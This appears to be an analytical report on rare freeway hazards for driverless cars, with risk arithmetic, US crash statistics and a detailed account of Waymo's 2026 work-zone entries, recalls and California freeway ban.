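An individual driver encounters the same event far less often than a fleet does. In March 2026 Waymo equated 170 million miles with 200 human lifetimes of driving, or 850,000 miles each. At that lifetime mileage, only about one driver in 12 would ever see an event that occurs once per 10 million miles. An experienced driver may therefore call a situation extraordinary that the fleet's engineers consider routine because it comes up twice a month.

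Waymo's fleet encounters rare freeway events less often than its total mileage suggests. Waymo offered freeway rides in only some of its operating areas, and many trips there don't need a freeway. If a tenth of the fleet's 4 million weekly miles were on freeways, an event that occurs once per 10 million freeway miles would happen about once every 25 weeks.

Fleet growth by itself doesn't change the risk per mile. It helps engineers learn faster, but it also increases the total number of incidents. After 100 million miles of driving and fixing, the fleet with the mixture of hazards would still meet about 100 new surprises in a week of 4 million miles. Expansion also adds new roads and local habits. Koopman argues that collecting data and fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough while fleets were small. He also argues that a near miss that hurts nobody should already count as a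 safety failure, because as the miles add up, similar events will eventually hurt someone.

### The case that ordinary causes matter more

One good argument against focusing so much on rare events is that human drivers mostly kill people in ordinary ways, by speeding, driving drunk, falling asleep or looking at their phones. An ADS does none of these things. Waymo (2026) credits its safety record to a driver that is never distracted, impaired or tired. If a few familiar causes account for most of the harm, removing them saves many lives, even if many rare hazards remain.

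Waymo's record so far suggests that its fleet's remaining failures are not unusually violent. Across 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The reduction is larger for the worst crashes, whereas unusually violent failures should have made it smaller. However, most of those miles were presumably on surface streets, where lower speeds limit the harm from a strange mistake.

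Koopman replied in a 2024 presentation that robots can fail even if they don't drive drunk. An ADS may also fail in situations that people find easy. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 90 from ordinary causes and 10 in unusual situations. An ADS that prevents 95% of the ordinary crashes but has twice as many in unusual situations would have 24.5 crashes, about 75% fewer than the human drivers, and more than 80% of them would happen in unusual situations. So a fleet can be much safer than people while rare events cause most of its remaining crashes. The two sides disagree less about the facts than they appear to, because one is describing the total number of crashes and the other the causes of those that remain.

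The more direct challenge to the heavy-tail argument is that a car can handle an event safely without recognising it. The car needs to detect that something solid is in its lane and which way is clear, whether the object is a mattress or a sofa. Waymo describes a separate onboard system that checks every path its driving software generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that risk a collision. In the risk formula, a general defence like this lowers pᵢ for thousands of events at once, including ones nobody has listed. If it handled 99% of the unseen hazards in the second fleet, the gap between failures after a billion miles would be 2.7 million miles instead of 27,000.

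Koopman recommended a similar arrangement in his 2018 talk, with a simple "checker" guarding a complicated "doer", but he said perception was uniquely difficult to assure. A checker can't avoid an object that the sensors have missed. It is also likely to be weaker when avoiding danger depends on understanding what a scene means. If a lane closed off by cones is empty for the first few hundred metres, a path into it passes a collision check. The check on traffic laws helps only if the software has recognised that the lane is closed. General collision avoidance therefore works well for strange objects but much less well for closures, hand signals and police traffic control.

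### Evidence that would settle how heavy the tail is

The most useful evidence would be a log of every surprise a fleet meets, including the harmless ones, with a definition of "new" that stays fixed from year to year. Engineers could then plot how many new kinds of surprise occur per million miles over time. That rate drops almost to zero in a fleet like the first one and hardly changes in a fleet like the second. Crash reports can't replace such a log, because most surprises don't end in a crash. One new way to stop in a fast lane also matters more than a thousand new ways to block a driveway, so each entry would need an estimate of the harm it could have caused.

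A second test would measure how well the general defences work. The operator would run an old version of its software, in simulation, on the kinds of event that the fleet first met after that version was finished. The share it handled safely would show how well the software copes with events nobody prepared it for. If that share were high, the number of unseen hazards would be much less alarming.

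Moving to a new city is a natural experiment of this sort. In 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than the human benchmark. This is evidence against each new city bringing many new common dangers, but it is weak evidence about rare, severe ones. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries there, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 30% chance of having none.

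*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that practitioners can keep adding test scenarios but lack reliable ways to tell whether their collections are comprehensive or realistic.

It also matters whether serious failures are new or repeated. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones several times in 2026. Work zones are ordinary, and Waymo gave construction its own category in WOD-E2E, so these failures seem to be better evidence of insufficient training or ineffective repairs than of an endless variety of hazards. But by Li and colleagues' practical definition, a closure that the latest fix doesn't cover is a new kind of failure, even if it looks familiar to people. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know how each closure differed from the ones the software could already handle.

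## The main kinds of freeway edge case and what each demands

Waymo's repeated failures in 2026 happened in work zones, but a freeway fleet must also handle many other unusual situations. American statistics on these situations come almost entirely from crashes between human drivers. They cover the people who died, but seldom the drivers who met the same hazard and got past it, so they show which hazards are deadly better than they show how often a driverless car will meet one. The times below assume a car at 65 mph (29 metres a second) that responds in half a second and needs about 75 metres to stop on a dry road.

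### Debris and lost loads

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates in *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) that debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes and 72 deaths a year on American roads of all kinds from 2018 to 2023. The foundation read 901 Michigan police reports to find what proportion of suspected debris crashes really involved debris, then applied the results to national data. Tyres were the most common object, but the reports also mentioned sofas, mattresses, a chicken coop and a cattle trough. An earlier foundation study found that debris crashes were about four times as likely as other crashes to happen on a major highway, according to ABC7's *New Study Shows Risks of Road Debris in Highway Crashes*.

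Crashes that happened after a driver avoided an object made up 11% of the crashes but 49% of the deaths. They resulted in about 6 deaths per 1,000 crashes, compared with 0.8 when a vehicle hit something lying in the road. This comparison exaggerates the danger of swerving, because a driver who swerves and hits nothing never appears in a crash report. Even so, it supports the foundation's advice that hitting debris is sometimes less dangerous than swerving suddenly.

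An ADS has to judge whether an object in the road is solid, whether it is moving and whether the car can pass over it. At freeway speed, the car reaches an object 150 metres ahead in five seconds, which is enough time for one lane change. But a tyre at that distance may return only a few lidar points per sweep, or none on a coarser sensor. Debris, which Xu and colleagues define to include animals and furniture, is one of the largest categories in the public dataset of difficult scenes from Waymo's logs. All the crash evidence comes from human drivers.

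### A mattress falls 60 metres ahead

Suppose a mattress falls from a truck 60 metres ahead of a robotaxi while both vehicles are travelling at 65 mph. A car is alongside the robotaxi in the next lane, a barrier is on the other side, and another car follows 25 metres behind.

The mattress is also moving at 65 mph when it falls off the truck. If it lands flat and slides, slowing at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 84 metres. The robotaxi then has 144 metres to stop and needs only moderate braking, at about 3.3 metres per second squared. If the mattress catches the wind, it could lose most of its speed within a few tens of metres. In the worst case, it stops immediately, 60 metres ahead of the robotaxi.

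In that case full braking slows the robotaxi to 32 mph but doesn't prevent the impact. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, and the robotaxi releases its brakes as it reaches the mattress, the two cars come within about 3 metres of each other without touching. If the robotaxi instead keeps braking towards a standstill, the car behind hits it at a closing speed of about 23 mph.

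Swerving is worse. For a smooth sideways move, the peak sideways acceleration is

a = 2π × y / T²

where y is the distance moved and T is the time taken. After responding, the robotaxi has 1.56 seconds before it reaches the mattress. A full lane change of 3.7 metres would take about 9.5 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. Moving 2 metres, just enough to miss the mattress, would take about 5.1, which is possible on a dry road. But a car 2 metres wide has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane, so the robotaxi would hit its neighbour.

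The third choice is to hit the mattress without braking. A 30-kilogram mattress would take less than 1 mph off the speed of a 2,200-kilogram car, and the impact would probably hurt nobody. But the mattress could cover the sensors or jam under a wheel, and both are more dangerous at 65 mph than at 32. The best plan is therefore to brake hard in lane, hit the mattress if it is still there, then check the sensors and leave the freeway.

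If the object is a steel toolbox, or a person who has fallen from a motorcycle, the robotaxi should keep braking even at the risk of a rear-end collision. Hard braking is the right first move whatever the object is, so the software has about two more seconds to identify it before deciding whether to release the brakes.

A planner may brake too gently if its scoring weights comfort heavily. Xu and colleagues argue that comfort should come second in an emergency, such as a falling scooter. Noticing a loose load early is better still. Waymo (2026) has demonstrated a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that can generate scenes such as a vehicle carrying precariously balanced furniture. A robotaxi that drops back to 90 metres behind such a vehicle can stop even in the worst case.

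### Vehicles stopped in a lane

About 566 people a year died between 2016 and 2018 in crashes that involved a disabled vehicle and in which poor visibility was probably a factor. This estimate covers all kinds of road and comes from Spicer, Bahouth and colleagues' *Frequency and cost of crashes, fatalities, and injuries involving disabled vehicles* (2021). A maker of hazard lighting commissioned the research, according to CollisionWeek's *Study Says Stopped-Vehicle Crashes Result in Hundreds of Fatalities Yearly* (2021), and had an interest in a high estimate.

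A robotaxi that detects a stopped car 250 metres away has more than eight seconds to change lanes. It has far less time when the vehicle in front hides the stopped car and swerves at the last moment. At a following distance of two seconds, or 58 metres, the robotaxi would hit the stopped car at 34 mph even with full braking. It can avoid this by leaving a gap of at least 2.6 seconds and by treating sudden lane changes farther ahead as a sign that something is blocking the road.

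The best-documented failures, including Ford's two fatal crashes, come from supervised driver assistance. An automated driving system with lidar can measure the distance to a stopped car directly, so it doesn't have to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed as Ford's cruise control did. It still has to determine early that the car is stopped rather than slow, and that nobody is standing beside it.

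### Wrong-way drivers

Wrong-way crashes are much rarer than debris crashes but kill nearly ten times as many people. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026) counts 699 deaths in 2023, up from 373 in 2014, and 5,730 over the decade. Those totals include deaths on divided main roads that aren't freeways. About 81% of the wrong-way drivers crashed in the dark, and about 70% had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. Drivers aged 80 and over had about 20 times the odds of being the wrong-way driver compared with drivers in their fifties.

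If a robotaxi and a wrong-way car are both doing 65 mph, recognising the other car at 400 metres instead of 200 gives the robotaxi 6.9 seconds before they meet instead of 3.4. The robotaxi has to detect the other vehicle and recognise which way it is travelling. This is harder on a bend, where the headlights of ordinary traffic beyond the median can appear straight ahead. A robotaxi that braked hard for all of them would itself be dangerous. A good map helps, as do sensors that measure closing speed. Prediction software also has to allow for a driver continuing in a direction that almost nobody takes.

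When a wrong-way driver approaches, the robotaxi should usually brake and move to the right. A wrong-way driver who keeps to their own right is in the lane next to the median, so a robotaxi that normally stays out of that lane is already safer.

The freeway evidence on this hazard comes from crashes of human-driven vehicles, but one ADS crash at a surface-street junction resembles it. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of the collision, which happened in Los Angeles in September 2026. A speeding SUV crossed three lanes, continued against the direction of traffic and hit a slowing Waymo car head-on. Waymo's report mentions no attempt to steer away, but there may have been too little time to do so.

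### People on foot

Walking is illegal on most freeways, yet 1,160 pedestrians died on interstates and other freeways in 2024, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Pedestrians* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Pedestrians made up nearly a fifth of the roughly 6,200 deaths on interstates and urban freeways that year. Software that has rarely encountered a pedestrian on a freeway would be poorly prepared for one of the main ways people die there.

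IIHS's *Land use plays a role in pedestrian freeway fatalities* (2019) reports that of 2,518 pedestrians who died on freeways from 2015 to 2017, 42% were trying to cross and only 18% were there because of a disabled vehicle. Most died at night. A collision at 55 mph kills about nine in ten pedestrians.

A person walking at 1.4 metres a second takes 2.6 seconds to cross one lane. In that time a robotaxi covers 77 metres, about its full stopping distance. It therefore has to start braking as the person steps into its lane, and earlier on a wet road. Waiting until it is certain that the person will cross would leave too little distance to stop, so it should slow down or move over when it detects anyone on the shoulder.

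An ADS under human supervision has already failed this way on a surface street. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers could more easily make the same omission for a freeway, where nobody is supposed to cross.

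### Crash scenes and emergency vehicles

More than 2,100 people died outside disabled vehicles at the roadside from 2019 to 2023, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Circumstances of Roadside Fatalities* (2026). They included police, tow-truck operators, motorists and people who had stopped to help. The real number is probably higher. An earlier study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) identified 123 roadside assistance workers struck and killed by vehicles between 2015 and 2021, nearly four times the number found in national crash data alone. Of those 123 deaths, 89% happened where the speed limit was at least 55 mph, and 84% happened with no sign of rain, snow or a slippery road.

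Flashing lights are visible from far away, so an ADS often has ten seconds or more to respond, but the scene is difficult to understand. A fire engine may stand at an angle across two lanes to shield the people behind it, flares may close a lane that has no cones, and an officer's gesture overrides the lane markings. Every state requires drivers to move over or slow down for stopped emergency vehicles. A robotaxi should move over or slow down early, expect people to step into the open lane, and stop when it can't tell which way the officer wants it to go.

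ADSs have failed to follow hand signals in documented cases. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and describes robotaxis that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This suggests a problem beyond noticing the officer. A "stop" gesture may last a second, but it remains in force until the officer changes it, so the software has to remember the gesture when the officer turns away. Also in November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass a police line that was holding traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*).

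Supervised driver assistance has had more severe failures. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's system after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes.

### Motorcycles riding between lanes

California, where Waymo ran much of its freeway service, allows motorcyclists to ride between lanes of traffic. Across all types of US road, 6,335 motorcyclists died in 2023, but that total does not show how many were riding between lanes.

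Suppose traffic is moving at 30 mph and a motorcyclist comes up between the lanes at 45. During a five-second lane change, the rider gains about 34 metres on the robotaxi. The ADS therefore has to check at least that far back before moving, along a narrow gap between rows of cars where a van can hide a motorcycle. If it can't see far enough, it should wait, or signal and drift slowly towards the line to give a rider time to react. It should also avoid wandering within its lane, since even a small sideways move can close the gap.

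Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) discusses a surface-street collision between a motorcyclist and a Waymo car that a test driver was driving manually. The driver was concentrating on a car merging ahead. In Waymo's simulation, the software tracked both vehicles and avoided the crash by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane. The result shows the advantage of looking in every direction at once, but it is Waymo's own reconstruction of one event at city speed. According to eWeek, Waymo also tested its cars with lane-splitting motorcyclists on closed courses and in simulation before the freeway launch.

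### Sudden queues

A crash often leads to another in the traffic that backs up behind it. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calls this a secondary crash, a term that covers crashes at the original scene and in queues in either direction. Thousands of motorists die or are injured each year in the wake of an earlier crash, according to Rutgers CAIT's *Making roads safer for first responders*, though this figure is imprecise and doesn't separate deaths from injuries.

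The back of a queue moves towards approaching traffic. If 2,000 vehicles an hour arrive at 65 mph in a lane blocked by a crash, and each takes up 7.5 metres once it stops, the queue grows backwards at about 11 mph. After ten minutes its end is nearly two miles from the crash, perhaps just over a hill. An ADS can't count on a warning sign. Responders are supposed to estimate the queue's length and place warnings ahead of it, but *Multivehicle collision and post-crash fire on Interstate 70* (2025) notes that this can be hard for those without experience or training.

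A robotaxi that sees a queue from 250 metres away has more than eight seconds to respond and can brake gently. If the crest of a hill hides the queue, it may have only three seconds. It should slow before crests and bends when traffic reports or brake lights suggest a queue, and leave room in front when it stops.

The robotaxi also has to watch the traffic behind it, because it can brake perfectly for a queue and still be hit from behind. In May 2024, a car doing about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone hit a Waymo vehicle from behind on Interstate 10 in Los Angeles, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. The ADS was driving, with a test driver aboard. A car at that speed gains about 9 metres a second on one doing 65 mph, so it closes a 50-metre gap in just over five seconds. If the robotaxi has stopped, the car closes the same gap in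 1.3 seconds.

### Spray, smoke, ice and standing water

From 2007 to 2016, crashes in bad weather or on slick roads killed nearly 5,000 Americans a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The figure covers all kinds of road and includes crashes that would have happened anyway in dry weather.

These conditions affect different parts of the driving system. Droplets behind a truck reflect lidar pulses and can look like a solid object, and they also dirty the camera lenses. Thick smoke can block both cameras and lidar, leaving radar, which passes through smoke but gives a coarser picture. Ice can look like a wet road, and the car may not detect how slippery it is until a wheel begins to slip. The sensors can't measure the depth of standing water, which can lift the tyres off the road surface so that neither steering nor braking works.

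A car should be able to stop within the distance its sensors can cover. If smoke cuts that to 50 metres, a robotaxi at 65 mph would reach an obstacle at that distance in 1.7 seconds. To stop in time, it must slow to about 40 mph on a wet road that allows braking at 4 metres per second squared, or to about 21 mph on ice that allows only 1. Human drivers behind may slow much less. The safest choice is usually to leave the freeway before the smoke or ice, which requires a forecast, a road report or a warning from another car in the fleet.

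Waymo's approved conditions exclude widespread snow and ice, but that exclusion may not cover a single frozen bridge on an otherwise clear road. The worst pile-ups on record involved human drivers. In October 2023, smoke and fog on Interstate 55 in Louisiana led to a chain of crashes that involved more than 150 vehicles and killed at least seven people.

### Forced merges on short ramps

Some old freeways have very little room for joining traffic. On the Arroyo Seco Parkway in Los Angeles, which opened in 1940, some ramps end in a stop sign right beside the traffic lanes. There appears to be no separate national count of deaths at short ramps, and the evidence on them comes mostly from human driving.

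On a ramp with 100 metres for accelerating, a robotaxi that enters at 25 mph has just over five seconds to reach 60 mph and find a gap. If vehicles in the nearest lane pass at random, every two seconds on average, only about one gap in seven lasts four seconds or more. A cautious planner may reject every gap and stop the car at the end of the ramp. Merging is then harder, because the car needs almost ten seconds to reach 65 mph from rest at 3 metres per second squared. A vehicle already travelling at 65 mph gains 141 metres on it in that time, so the car needs a gap of about six seconds, and only one gap in 20 is that long.

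A robotaxi joining the freeway should choose a gap early, while still on the ramp, and match its speed to the gap. This often works only if another driver makes room, so the robotaxi has to judge from small changes in that driver's speed whether they are yielding. When the robotaxi is already on the freeway and another car is joining, it should change lanes or adjust its speed before the ramp ends.

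### How heavy trucks differ

A federal brake standard requires most new truck tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres) when loaded. A truck braking at that rate after a half-second response needs about 104 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 75 metres for the robotaxi. In the mattress example, the truck would still be going about 46 mph at impact.

Swerving is a worse option for a truck than for a car. A loaded trailer with a high centre of gravity can tip over at a sideways acceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, so by the formula above, a lane change must take at least 2.6 seconds, or 76 metres at 65 mph. Hard braking on a slippery road can also swing the trailer into the next lane or fold the tractor and trailer together (jackknifing). The planner has to predict the trailer's path separately from the tractor's, and the sensors need a clear view along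 both sides of a trailer that may be 16 metres long.

Trucks rarely drive the wrong way, but they are often in the path of a vehicle that does. In the AAA Foundation's data on wrong-way crashes, large trucks and buses made up 1.5% of the wrong-way vehicles and 16% of the vehicles travelling correctly. A truck has less chance than a car of steering out of the way.

A driverless truck that stops on a freeway or its shoulder has nobody aboard to put out warning devices. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to switch on the hazard lights at once and, within ten minutes, to put out three devices such as reflective triangles. On a divided highway, these go about 3, 30 and 60 metres behind the truck. In December 2024, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused a request from Waymo and Aurora to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, but it granted Aurora a temporary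 waiver in October 2025. Beacons start working immediately and spare a person a dangerous walk along the shoulder, but a triangle 60 metres back gives a driver at 65 mph two more seconds of warning.

| Kind of edge case | US frequency or deaths | Time available at 65 mph | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 53,000 crashes and 72 deaths a year, all roads | 5 s from 150 m; 2 s from 60 m | Telling harmless objects from dangerous ones |
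| Stopped vehicle | 566 deaths a year, all roads | 8.6 s from 250 m; 2 s if hidden | Another vehicle blocking the view |
| Wrong-way driver | 699 deaths in 2023, divided highways | 3.4 s from 200 m | Recognising direction and finding a way out |
| Person on foot | 1,160 deaths in 2024, freeways | 2.6 s for a person to cross a lane | Darkness, and acting before the person steps out |
| Crash scene | Over 2,100 roadside deaths in 2019–23 | Often 10 s or more | Understanding gestures and improvised closures |
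| Motorcycle between lanes | No separate count | About 5 s during a lane change in slow traffic | Seeing a narrow vehicle behind others |
| Sudden queue | Thousands of deaths and injuries a year, all secondary crashes | 8.6 s from 250 m; about 3 s over a crest | Hidden queues and fast traffic behind |
| Bad weather | Nearly 5,000 deaths a year in 2007–16, all roads | 1.7 s with 50 m of visibility | Losing sight and grip together |
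| Short ramp | No separate count | About 5 s on a 100 m ramp | Finding a gap without stopping |

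## Freeway construction zones: the failures of 2026 and why the fix did not hold

Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed freeway lanes or ramps at least 24 times between April and November 2026. Nearly all the documented cases involved work zones, stretches of road closed or altered for construction or maintenance. Waymo changed its operations or software three times in response, but its cars drove into closures again after each change.

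### The spring failures and the first recall

Waymo described the spring events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Both were weekend days, when highway agencies often schedule large closures. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo made operational changes to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

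On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo on Highway 101 that month, described what was probably one of these events in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). He said the car tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up. A highway patrol car chased the Waymo, which eventually left the work zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

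The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo said publicly that it had paused freeway rides to work "recent technical learnings" into its software (SFist, 2026). On 8 June, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall is mainly a legal step that puts a defect on the public record, because the operator owns the cars and can update them itself. Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

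Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Riders seem to have waited longer, since *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return to freeways in late July. Waymo may therefore have started with limited operations.

According to the recall report, the new software was better at recognising freeway work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to make more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one.

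### Eleven more entries and the November ban

Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. According to Rivers, a second recall, 26E086, lists eight such events between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. The recall lists three more events on 9 November, when three cars drove into lanes that a crew had coned off.

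The California DMV based its order on two events. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280. The Burlingame entries are presumably among the eight in the recall, but their date is unclear. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on 17 November, places them "last week", which fits the three entries of 9 November better. The date matters because the last software update came between 5 and 9 November.

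The DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November, along with a separate one over manual traffic control. By 30 November, it still had no remedy for the closed-lane defect and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways instead.

### Missing a closure, or ranking it too low

The June recall report gives two causes. The software could fail to recognise the work zone, or it could inappropriately prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The report joins these causes with "and/or" and doesn't say how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each problem or what the other hazards were.

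A simple planner shows how either cause can send a car between cones. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 65 mph beside a coned-off lane. Traffic ahead is braking and a truck is close behind, so staying in lane carries some risk of a collision. The coned-off lane is empty as far as the sensors reach. The planner compares two costs:

cost of staying = 1,000 × chance of a collision in its own lane + 5 for delay

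cost of entering = 1,000 × chance of a collision in the other lane + penalty × chance that the lane is closed

The figures in the table are invented. The chance of a collision in the empty lane is set at 0.1%, which counts as 1 point. The planner chooses whichever option has fewer points.

| Chance that the lane is closed | Collision risk in own lane | Penalty for a closed lane | Cost of staying | Cost of entering | Result |
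|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 50 | 25 | 21 | Enters |
| 100% | 2% | 50 | 25 | 51 | Stays |
| 100% | 6% | 50 | 65 | 51 | Enters |
| 100% | 6% | 500 | 65 | 501 | Stays |
| 2% | 6% | 500 | 65 | 11 | Enters |

In the first row, the car enters the lane because the software can't determine with confidence whether it is closed. In the third, the software identifies the closure with certainty, but the planner still ranks it below the risk from surrounding traffic. Raising the penalty tenfold corrects that ranking but doesn't help in the last row, where the software almost entirely misses the closure. Engineers therefore have to fix both recognition and ranking, as Waymo tried to do with its June remedy.

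The penalty has to account for dangers that the car can't yet detect. Workers and parked equipment may be half a kilometre down the lane, beyond sensor range, so the calculated collision risk is tiny as the car enters. But with a very large penalty, a robotaxi may stay out of a lane that cones appear to close even when a worker is waving traffic into it, and it could end up stopped in front of moving traffic.

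A car that changes lanes smoothly can pass between the cones along a straight freeway closure without touching them. Where the speed limit is 65 mph, federal guidance lets crews place these cones up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart, and a car 2 metres wide straddles the lane line for about 34 metres during a four-second lane change. At the start of a closure, where the cones slant across the lane, the guidance puts them no more than about 20 metres apart, so the same manoeuvre would hit at least one.

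A car that enters a work zone without recognising it is in an empty lane with nothing to make it slow down. Getting out means crossing the cones again into dense traffic, which the planner may score as worse than carrying on. This could explain why Slade's car sped up, although nobody has published its logs. Slowing down inside a suspected work zone is a useful second defence, because a car at 25 mph can stop in a fifth of the distance it needs at 65.

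Waymo had a similar problem with flooding that spring. In May it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because they could drive onto flooded roads with higher speed limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The recall followed an incident in San Antonio in which one entered a flooded lane. Software that checks mainly for solid objects can classify both flooded and coned-off lanes as clear road.

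### When notices, maps and sensors disagree

A robotaxi can get information about a closure from an agency's notice, its stored map or its own sensors. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 Los Angeles that transport agencies are already feeding construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. This data could keep a car from planning a route through a closed ramp.

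Each source can be wrong or incomplete. A notice may give a start time of 9 p.m. when the crew finishes placing cones at 9:40, or name the wrong lane. A crew repairing storm damage may publish nothing at all. The stored map usually shows the road as it was before the work began. The sensors detect current conditions, but only within their range, and a truck can hide the cones until the last few seconds.

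The software has to combine these sources, and a missing notice can lead it to dismiss what the sensors correctly detect. Suppose one stretch of freeway in 500 has a closed lane. The cameras pick up a few half-hidden cones, which are 50 times as likely to appear beside a closed lane as beside an open one. The chance that the lane is closed is then about 9%. If an agency has also announced a closure there, and such announcements are right 70% of the time, the chance rises to 99%.

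Suppose instead that the feed lists no closure, and the software takes this as good evidence that the lane is open, lowering the starting chance of a closure to one in 5,000. The same cones then raise it to only 1%. With the lower collision risk in the table and a penalty of 500, the robotaxi would stay out of the lane at a 9% chance of closure but drive into it at 1%. So the software should treat an announced closure as a strong warning, but lower its estimate very little when the feed lists none.

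The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before its cars arrived. It is unclear from the recall report whether the notices reached the routing software. Waymo decided to improve how it identified planned closures, which suggests that its existing method was weak. But notices were not the only problem, because the cars also drove past the closure signs at the ramps.

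### Why several cars fail on the same night

Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a row of cones, another arriving ten minutes later in the same light and traffic will probably misread it too. This is the most likely reason three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. The recall report gives the location of the seven entries on 18 May only as "the San Francisco Bay Area", so they may have involved one closure or several.

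Shared failures also make a period without incidents weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 20 robotaxis pass a freeway closure every night. In one fleet, each car has an independent 5% chance of driving into the closure. In another, the closure layout varies independently from night to night, and one layout in 20 causes all 20 cars to drive in, while the rest cause none. Both fleets average one entry per night, but the first has almost no chance of going 30 nights without an entry, while the second has about a 21% chance. If Waymo's failures resemble the second fleet's, a month without entries is weak evidence that a fix has worked.

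For the same reason, seven entries in one night may be a single failure that seven cars repeated, so they don't count as seven independent pieces of evidence about the failure rate. Each entry still endangers workers, and a crew that has just avoided one car may have several more on the way.

When one car in a connected fleet enters a closure, the operator can route every other car around it. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices the first entry. The June recall report gives no times for the seven entries, so it doesn't show whether a faster warning would have prevented the later ones.

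### The traffic break on Interstate 280

Police routinely use traffic breaks, in which patrol cars slow traffic and hold it behind them while somebody clears a hazard from the road ahead. Potter reports that California Highway Patrol officers were running one on northbound Interstate 280, near John Daly Boulevard, on Friday 6 November. A Waymo car reached the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. One officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo rejoined the queue.

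Other accounts make the car seem more aggressive. Rivers writes that it briefly drove on the shoulder. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, writes that it tried to speed past two patrol cars in the fast lane, then tried to get around an officer who had swerved. Barmann also places the event early in the following week.

Patrol cars marked this closure without any cones. Software that treats them as ordinary slow vehicles will register a usable gap beside them. It may also mistake an officer's swerve, which is a signal to stay back, for erratic driving and try to move away from it. Barmann asks whether a Waymo recognises police without flashing lights, and the published accounts don't settle that.

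The June software probably did little to help at a traffic break on an otherwise normal freeway. According to the recall report, it improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The improvement may not have applied elsewhere.

Better communication might have helped, but there was very little time for it. Under new California rules, operators must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can use electronic boundaries to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 900 metres in 30 seconds. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after this event.

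### Why the fix did not hold

According to the public record, every car capable of driverless operation had the June software by 29 June, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Another update on 6 November didn't prevent three more entries on 9 November. Waymo has not publicly explained why the June remedy failed, so the possible reasons below are inferences.

The fix most likely failed because the engineers had corrected the software's handling of the closures they had recordings of, and the autumn closures differed in ways that affected how the software responded. Closures can differ in the spacing of their cones, the side of the road they block, the traffic hiding them or the lighting. The work-zone simulations by Ghosh and colleagues also suggest this, but nobody outside Waymo has compared its spring and autumn closures in detail.

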